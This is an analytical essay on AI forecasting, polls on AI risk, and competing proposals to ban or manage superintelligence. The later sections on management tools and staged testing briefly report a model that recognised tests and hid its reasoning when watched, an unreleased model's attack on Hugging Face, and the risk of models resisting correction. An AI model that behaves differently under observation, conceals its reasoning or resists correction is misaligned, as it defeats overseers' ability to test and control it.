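AI researchers have often underestimated progress in their own field. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a project that regularly asks computer scientists, economists and other experts for forecasts. In one round, the median expert expected the best AI to score 14% on the hard problems of the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of these problems, about five years earlier than expected, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The problems change over time, so later scores could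 be lower.

Their long-range forecasts have moved the same way. In 2016, the researchers AI Impacts surveyed gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061. In 2022 they put that date at 2059, and a year later, after ChatGPT's release, at 2047.

Expertise may not help much in predicting when AI will reach a given ability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports when three groups expected AI to succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the public 2037.

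AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews an earlier online survey about 2025, which Epoch AI helped to analyse. Taken together, the participants were about right on AI test scores, but they underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow and overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

Forecasters can check their predictions of AI test scores against the actual results, but nobody can check an estimate of extinction risk in this way. A record of underestimating AI's abilities also doesn't show whether researchers overestimate or underestimate its dangers. Faster progress is a reason for more concern because it leaves less time for safety work, but it may also bring better tools for that work.

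### What scientists gain from AI

Scientists do not seem to adopt AI only because it improves their work. Aiken et al. (2026) cite a 2025 survey in which 58% of researchers worldwide used AI tools, up from 37% a year earlier, but only 27% felt adequately trained. Among American respondents, 22% expected AI to improve the quality of their work. Aiken et al. blame a system that rewards speed and volume.

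Speeding up one stage of research may not speed up the whole. Suppose a laboratory thinks of ten hypotheses a month and can test ten. If AI helps it think of 15 but testing capacity stays the same, the backlog grows by five a month and the laboratory still produces ten results, because testing is now the bottleneck. The extra ideas can still help, since the laboratory can test the best ten of the 15. But time saved on desk work is a poor measure of how much faster science makes discoveries.

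Scientists may also misjudge how much time AI saves them, because they have to guess how long the work would have taken without it. METR (2026) warns that people are unreliable at this, citing its trial in which programmers wrongly believed that AI had sped them up. METR's own staff gave lower estimates of AI's value than any other group in its survey of AI use, perhaps because they knew about that trial.

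### What the public wants

Public fear of AI predates September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone, and the heads of several AI companies called for slower development. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In the same poll, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

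After Coxon's resignation, several news organisations commissioned new polls. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC polled 2,140 American adults on 24–28 September, according to Interfax's *Большинство американцев выступают за замедление развития ИИ*. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% at about the right speed and 8% too slowly. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast".

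Wanting AI to slow down is different from wanting it to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a YouGov poll of 2,051 American adults, conducted for the broadcaster on 16–18 September. Very few wanted to stop AI completely, partly because most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in a poll for The Economist that month, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks very serious.

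In the European Union, 80% of people agreed that governments should regulate AI carefully "even if this means that AI developers face some constraints", while only 15% preferred as few restrictions as possible. The Brussels Times' *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools* (2026) reports these figures from Eurobarometer, the European Commission's series of polls. The question makes regulation sound easy to accept, because it mentions constraints only on developers. Still, YouGov found a similar preference in its 2025 survey of seven EU countries, where between 55% and 73% of people thought effective regulation was more important than encouraging development.

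People elsewhere are often more positive about AI. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries. Stanford HAI reports that the share of people worldwide who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. These questions are about AI in general or products people already use, so the answers do not contradict fears about what companies may build next.

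### How wording changes support for a ban

Two American polls on pausing AI, published in the same month, got quite different results. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* names no outside sponsor for that poll. Politico commissioned the other poll from Public First, which put the same choice to people in six countries. Its American figures come from The Blaze's *Poll* (2026).

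| | Data for Progress | Public First for Politico |
|---|---|---|
| People asked | More than 1,300 likely voters | 2,064 adults |
| Question | Support or oppose a temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | Pause because AI is good enough now, to reduce the risks, or continue for significant benefits |
| For the pause or ban | 68% | 48% |
| Against it | 25% | 31% |
| Neither | About 7% | 22% |

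The stricter policy got 20 points more support, partly because so many people in Politico's poll had no opinion. Leaving out people with no opinion in both polls gives 73% and 61%, a gap of 12 points. The rest may come from mentioning the benefits of continuing, from describing a bill with two parts, or from asking likely voters instead of all adults. A fair test would randomly split one sample in half and give each half a different wording.

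The Data for Progress question also doesn't separate the parts of the bill, so someone who wants a pause but no permanent ban has to accept or reject both. An AI Policy Institute poll has the same problem. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that 83% of Americans favour "regulating or slowing" AI, which could mean anything from a labelling rule to a moratorium.

In Politico's poll of six countries, support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that between 31% and 40% wanted development to continue. So a pause was more popular than continuing in every country, but no country had a clear majority for it.

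Differences in question wording also make it hard to tell how much September's events changed people's minds. In Politico's poll, 63% of Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that AI would destroy humanity, ten points more than the share who had called this likely in Yahoo's poll a year earlier. But someone who puts the chance at 10% could reasonably call the risk moderate and the outcome unlikely. That person would count as worried in 2026 but not in 2025 without having changed their mind.

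### What popular support can achieve

These polls suggest that a politician could support a pause without offending most voters, which makes a pause more feasible than if the public opposed it. They do not show that voters would reward the politician. In 2023 the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, commissioned a YouGov poll of 1,118 Americans. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reports that 63% of voters wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence. Three years later the United States has no law that does so. Voters may care more about prices or health care, and companies that would lose money from a ban have a stronger reason to lobby than a voter who mildly supports one.

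Pollsters also seldom ask people what they would give up. A person may favour a pause but oppose one that delays a cancer treatment by five years or lets a rival country take the lead. Digi24 reports that majorities in several countries would accept falling behind for the sake of safer development. But nearly half of Trump voters thought the United States should stay ahead even if that meant taking risks. Support for a long ban would depend on how many people still accepted falling behind once they could see what other countries were gaining.

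## Proposals to ban superintelligence and proposals to manage it

Lawmakers who want to ban superintelligence have to specify what nobody may build, how inspectors would detect violations, and what would end the ban. Since October 2025, campaigners and legislators have proposed several answers. Others have proposed ways to manage AI while companies keep developing it.

### The case for a ban

The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter of October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues report in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that tens of thousands of people signed the letter. Miotti points out in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that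 the signatories include both Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser.

The conditions for lifting this ban are vague. AI researchers disagree so widely about the risk of extinction that broad agreement looks distant. If consensus means nine experts in ten, a small minority could keep the ban in place permanently. If it means a simple majority, governments could lift the ban while four experts in ten still thought superintelligence unsafe. A treaty, unlike an open letter, would have to specify how much agreement is required.

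Andrea Miotti's nonprofit, ControlAI, campaigns for a ban. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion, he argues that people decide when to use nuclear weapons, but a superintelligent system would pursue its own objectives. He sees no technical way to keep such a system under human control, and thinks AI's abilities are growing much faster than researchers' understanding of them, so he concludes that slowing down would only postpone the danger. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), he urges governments not to wait for another warning shot.

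In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, former British defence secretary Des Browne compares superintelligence with the first nuclear test. Scientists checked beforehand that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, but nobody has a comparable calculation for superintelligence. The lack of one is a good reason to demand evidence of safety from developers, though it does not show how likely disaster is.

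The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in the British Parliament on 8 September 2026 that would ban superintelligence in the UK and require the government to seek an international ban. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the government to support the bill, but the government considers it the wrong approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

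### The American bill and its "precursor" traits

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go further. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. According to the summary from Sanders's office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

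The bill's definition of superintelligence covers any AI that matches or exceeds people across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. This is much wider than the usual definition, which requires AI to be substantially better than people at all cognitive tasks. Frontier models outperform most people at programming, mathematics and translation, so a court might decide that companies have already built superintelligence.

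The bill would also forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six "precursor" traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. One is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another is the ability to hack into computers. Reason objects that the sponsors themselves say today's models have both abilities. Criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

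Forbidding traits is a sensible idea because a ban on building superintelligence comes too late once it exists, so lawmakers need to forbid some earlier step. But the list undermines the bill's promise that the pause on other AI is temporary. A company whose model had a forbidden trait would still be breaking the law after the pause ended, unless it could remove the trait. Sanders and Casar expect the new agency to supervise such removals, but nobody has shown that a developer can reliably remove hacking skills from a model that is otherwise excellent at programming.

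### A draft treaty with numbers in it

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligence built with current methods as an extinction threat. Their draft agreement is the most detailed design for a worldwide ban. It defines what is illegal by the number of operations (FLOP) used in training, which inspectors can estimate before anyone knows what a model can do:

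- Training with more than 10²⁴ operations is forbidden.
- Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ needs approval and monitoring.
- Anyone may train a smaller model without permission.
- Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips must keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The upper limit is a hundredth of the amount of training that defines a frontier model in California's law. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models that anybody can download, took four to five times as much training as the limit allows. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could lawfully train a new one on that scale. Scher and colleagues defend the low limit by arguing that nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

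The 16-chip rule is based on how long training takes. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might use half of that capacity. Sixteen chips would therefore perform 8 × 10¹⁵ useful operations a second and take 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks, to reach 10²² operations. Reaching 10²⁴ would take a hundred times as long, or about four years. The table repeats the calculation for larger groups of chips, assuming the same efficiency.

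| Number of chips | Time to reach 10²² | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 weeks | 4 years | 400 years |
| 1,000 | 6 hours | 23 days | 6 years |
| 100,000 | 3 minutes | 6 hours | 23 days |

Inspectors could therefore ignore a small laboratory with 16 chips, at least at first, but they would need to find a warehouse with 1,000. That many chips would cost around $31 million at 2025 prices and could pass the forbidden limit in under a month. The draft relies on sales records, electricity use, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to find existing chips. Inspectors would then need continuing physical access to the chips, because built-in tamper-proof monitoring does not yet exist.

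The United States and China would lead the coalition and run its council, and each could use its own intelligence services to check on the other. Penalties would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and countries could escalate to other ways of disrupting a forbidden project. The halt might last decades. It could end once researchers had a several-year record of solving alignment problems and an established consensus on how to align superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a monitored global project to build superintelligence.

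Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under the agreement the world would lose some beneficial AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. They also admit that the agreement would create some openings for authoritarian rule and that governments do not yet have the political will to sign it. They still think it is worthwhile because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable.

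### How better algorithms erode the limits

Limits on computing power weaken as researchers find more efficient ways to train AI models. According to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that pace, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in 4.2 years, and somebody with 16 unmonitored chips could train it in two weeks.

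To prevent this, inspectors could keep lowering the number of chips people may own without supervision. The limit would have to fall from 16 to one within about two and a half years, and below one soon afterwards, at which point the authorities would be monitoring ordinary computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the number of operations needed about sevenfold.

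The draft therefore restricts research as well as chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for governments to interview them and protect any whistleblowers. Inspectors of permitted training runs would also check that developers used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would suggest forbidden research.

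This part of the plan would have to work extremely well. If the restrictions only halved the pace of progress, 10²² operations would achieve what 10²⁴ do now after a little over eight years. To postpone that for 30 years, the coalition would have to keep efficiency gains below about 17% a year, compared with 200% today.

The draft may also be out of date. Its authors judged that it would be sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, and they aimed to halt development before AI could automate AI research. They warn that if such systems already exist, controls must cover running models as well as training them, which would be more intrusive. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because the company used AI in its research. Reason magazine, which reports the estimate, uses it to argue against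 the Sanders and Casar bill, but it is at least as serious a problem for MIRI's limits.

### Three bills for managing frontier AI

Members of the US Congress have made three main proposals for managing frontier AI, none of which has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

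| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed by | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who checks models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Rule for release | No binding federal safety standards | The government must approve each advanced model | Models must meet government standards |
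| Limits on the pace of development | None | None | The regulator could set them |

The first version of the FRONTIER Act, from July 2026, shows how much of such a law consists of definitions. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and larger developers would also have to publish a safety plan and pay for a yearly audit, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The text released by the office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The bill is the mildest of the three, but its first version would have let the commerce secretary suspend a company's development work if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers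 pushing?* (2026).

The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three. Evaluators would test models before companies used them internally as well as before release, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. The regulator could limit how fast capabilities grow and require companies to preserve meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The Act is also the only one with sponsors from both parties. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the Act would take 18 months to come into force. At the present pace, companies might release several generations of models in that time.

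The wording of a bill can leave large gaps in what it covers. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Department order a company to slow or shut down a powerful system after a serious incident, with fines of up to $20 million a day for refusing. Lieu and a colleague introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. But the bill excludes incidents that happen during structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

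California may act sooner. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* describes recommendations from the state government that would let the state order emergency shutdowns and limit how much computing power a company uses for AI that does AI research.

### Amodei's plan to slow down

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants AI to advance more slowly. His reasons for slowing down, published in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), were that companies were using AI to build its successors and that the attack on Hugging Face suggested how much harm a more capable system might do. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

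In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes five elements for a law: risk assessments, independent testing, outside evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that the speed limit might require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build the next one.

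Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and will keep each new frontier model out of research on AI capabilities for 14 days. These steps probably slow the field very little, because they bind only one company.

A compulsory waiting period could do much more. Suppose a company takes four months to build each model with the help of the previous one. A 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by about 12% and a 90-day wait by 75%. If AI cuts the building time to one month, the 90-day wait makes each cycle four times as long. The company could complete no more than about four cycles a year, however fast its models worked. The wait therefore slows development most when self-improvement is fastest, which is when people most need time to check the results.

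The proposed waiting period limits how often a new model can contribute to research, but not how much better each model is than the last. Companies can also keep using the previous model while they wait, so the wait achieves little if that model is nearly as good at research as the new one.

### Whether a law can define superintelligence

Critics of a ban say that no law can define superintelligence. The definition in the Sanders and Casar bill is evidence for their view, since it may cover models that millions of people already use. A narrower definition, such as being better than people at everything, would let a company argue that its model did not qualify because it was poor at a single task, and inspectors could test that claim only after the company had built the model.

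Supporters can avoid the problem by forbidding something that inspectors can measure in advance. MIRI's limit on training and California's proposed cap on computing power for automated research both do this. Such substitutes will always be imprecise. A limit of 10²⁴ operations would block many harmless models, and a dangerous one might eventually fall below it. Speed limits are also imprecise, but people accept them because drivers and the police can both check them, which makes them more useful than an order to drive safely. A ban defined this way is workable, but it covers much more than superintelligence.

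Managing AI also requires definitions. A company subject to the SAFE AI Act would want to know how the regulator measured "growth in capabilities", such as whether a model that doubles its score on a programming test but gets no better at medicine counts as growing fast. A mistake in this definition would do less harm than a mistake about what to ban, because the regulator could adjust its rule before the next model.

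### Rivals who continue

Amodei's main argument against stopping is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Scher and colleagues accept much of this premise. They estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would last perhaps two years before someone else caught up. They conclude that a ban must cover every country.

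Rivalry is therefore an argument against a ban in one country but not against an enforceable worldwide one. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause that included everybody. According to Hunt's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined. Amodei also objects that AI has great benefits and that people can build it safely. These objections would apply even to a universal pause, but he does not explain what would convince him that people can't build AI safely.

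A worldwide ban is still a long way off. Amodei's September essay called for a slowdown, which is much less than a ban. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump answered the essay with "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance. A government can also sign a ban and then cheat, as the biological weapons treaty showed, so a ban on superintelligence would need far better inspections than that treaty had.

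Pacing can start without an agreement, but a country cannot keep imposing 90-day waits indefinitely unless its rivals do the same.

### What people would give up

Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* argues that a ban meant to stop AI from helping a terrorist make a virus could also stop an advanced AI from designing a vaccine against it. It adds that AI might help against asteroids, climate change and famine.

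Supporters of a ban reply that it would leave existing AI in use. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) says that governments could stop companies tomorrow from building anything more powerful, and people could keep using ChatGPT as they do today. The AI Futures Project wants the United States and China to pause frontier research for a couple of years, and Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* argues that current models could drive years of growth in the meantime. MIRI's draft also exempts specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

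That reply is convincing for two years but much less so for thirty, because some of the missed improvements would be medicines. The vaccine example does not settle the matter either. Scher and colleagues point out that attackers may be faster than defenders. One group could design and release a virus in a few months. Once designed, a vaccine still needs trials, factories and distribution to billions of people, and AI speeds up only some of those steps.

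How much a ban would sacrifice depends on whether the benefits require superintelligence. A ban on general systems would sacrifice little if a specialised program can find new drugs, but it would give up the cures for most diseases if finding them takes a system that reasons better than any scientist in every field.

### The power a ban would give governments

Under MIRI's draft, officials would track chips, inspect data centres and question researchers about their work. Its limits on research are the most troubling part for a free society, because it is much harder to tell whether a researcher has been thinking about a banned subject than to inspect a building.

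Scher and colleagues answer that doing nothing carries a greater risk of tyranny, because if a company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, perhaps one to ten people could control the most powerful technology in history. They add that governments already restrict exports, inspect nuclear sites and limit what nuclear scientists may publish. The draft extends these powers, and a narrow mandate and public reporting could keep them in check.

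This argument compares a power that the state would certainly gain with one that a few executives might gain later, so how persuasive it is depends on how soon superintelligence is coming. It is also in tension with MIRI's main fear, that nobody will be able to control superintelligence, because in that case nobody could use it to become a tyrant. Both dangers can still be reasons for a ban, as long as they are treated as alternative outcomes.

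Licensing would also give officials great power. In June 2026 the US government cut off two Anthropic models by letter, without publishing its evidence. A regulator who could refuse a licence without giving reasons might favour some companies over others, whether or not the law was called a ban. Requiring regulators to publish their reasons and allowing companies to appeal would help under either system.

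### Whether the tools of management work

Managing AI relies on tests, and the tests have become harder to trust. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's model Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe, and the company released it anyway.

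Mowshowitz finds similar problems in several of Amodei's principles. A company could write a reassuring risk report if it wanted to, and a test does little if failing it has no consequences. Anthropic and OpenAI have given outside evaluators access, but less than employees get, partly to protect trade secrets.

Managing AI depends as much on staffing as on technique. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a framework in which a government agency must evaluate each frontier model but cannot block it, and the developer may release the model if the agency misses its deadline. A company would therefore benefit if the agency were overworked. The institute suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, government evaluators might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones.

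People who favour management can fairly answer that the tools for enforcing a ban are also untested. No government has ever tracked the world's AI chips or policed a worldwide limit on algorithms. Counting chips looks easier than judging a model's intentions, but hidden chips and banned algorithms are harder to find than the large data centres that people usually have in mind. Amodei adds that studying current models teaches researchers how to build AI well. That is true, but researchers could keep studying those models during a halt.

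### Voluntary promises

A company that voluntarily holds back can lose customers, investors and researchers to a competitor that doesn't. Rodriguez notes that in 2025 OpenAI wrote into its safety rules that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

Another weakness of Anthropic's delay, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, is that no outsider saw the original November date or can check when training starts, and the company decides for itself when its security is good enough. Safety research is also exempt from the 14-day wait, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research. The blog accepts that some delay occurred, because the company had disclosed one to investors in its stock market filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

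Anthropic's lobbying gives further reason for caution. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes a leaked draft law that the company circulated in October. Hashim judges it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it might make dangerous releases harder to prevent than they are now. Amodei's November proposals are considerably stronger than the draft. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition is dangerous but objects to letting the company winning the race set its pace.

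Amodei agrees that nobody should rely on the industry to regulate itself. He argues that good practices still spread, because recruits who choose Anthropic for a particular safety policy tell its rivals why. OpenAI did follow Anthropic in promising access to outside evaluators. But an embarrassed company can easily copy a policy like that, whereas a long delay could let a rival overtake it. So voluntary measures are useful mainly as trials of what a law might require, and they would be better trials if someone outside the company recorded the dates.

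### When one mistake is too many

Governments usually improve safety rules after accidents, but they could not do so after an accident that killed everyone. Browne argues that people will get no second chance, and that Britain's AI Security Institute cannot protect the country because companies submit to its evaluations voluntarily.

Those who want to manage superintelligence rather than ban it propose staged testing, in which evaluators would study each model before it gained more freedom and stop if they saw signs of danger. This works if dangerous behaviour appears in a weaker model first, or at least shows up in tests. But a model might behave well until it is capable enough to resist correction, in which case staged testing would fail. Nobody can rule that out while models can recognise when they are being tested.

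A release licence applies only after a company has trained a model and perhaps used it internally for months. The SAFE AI Act would require a check before internal use, and Amodei wants risk assessments before training, but only a limit on training itself would prevent a dangerous model from existing.

Contrary to Miotti's claim, slowing down can reduce the risk. If companies build ten more generations of models and each carries a 2% chance of a fatal mistake, the total risk is about 18%, whether the work takes five years or ten. If researchers use the extra years to halve the risk of each generation, the total drops to about 10%. Pacing therefore helps only as much as the safety work done in the extra time. But Scher and colleagues call a 10% risk unacceptable, so the same calculation can lead one person to favour pacing and another to favour a ban.

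### Where bans and management overlap

Proposals to ban superintelligence and proposals to manage it overlap. MIRI's draft combines a ban above 10²⁴ operations with licensing between 10²² and 10²⁴ and no restriction below 10²². The SAFE AI Act would set up a management system, but that system could forbid fully automated AI research. Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework would require any AI company worth $1 billion or more to get a charter from Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Congress could block such companies just by not voting on their charters.

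What separates the proposals is who has to act when nobody knows whether a model is safe.

| Proposal | What happens if the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Development stays forbidden |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Training above the limit stays forbidden |
| MONITOR Act | The company cannot release the model without approval |
| SAFE AI Act | It depends on standards that officials have yet to write |
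| FRONTIER Act | The company may continue unless the government intervenes |
| Framework examined by the Institute for Security and Technology | The company may release the model once the deadline passes |
| Anthropic's voluntary measures | Anthropic decides |

Two regulators could run the same test, get the same ambiguous result and reach opposite decisions, because one needs proof of safety to allow a system and the other needs proof of danger to block one. Licensing becomes a ban if officials never grant a licence, and a conditional ban would become management if scientists soon met its conditions.

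Both sides also need many of the same tools. Officials enforcing a 90-day wait would have to know which models a company was using for research, and those enforcing MIRI's treaty would have to know what the company's chips were computing. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI research, though they did not yet ask for a slowdown. Mowshowitz reprints their letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. MIRI's staged version begins with transparency and confidence-building between countries, which supporters of management could accept without agreeing to the ban that is supposed to follow.
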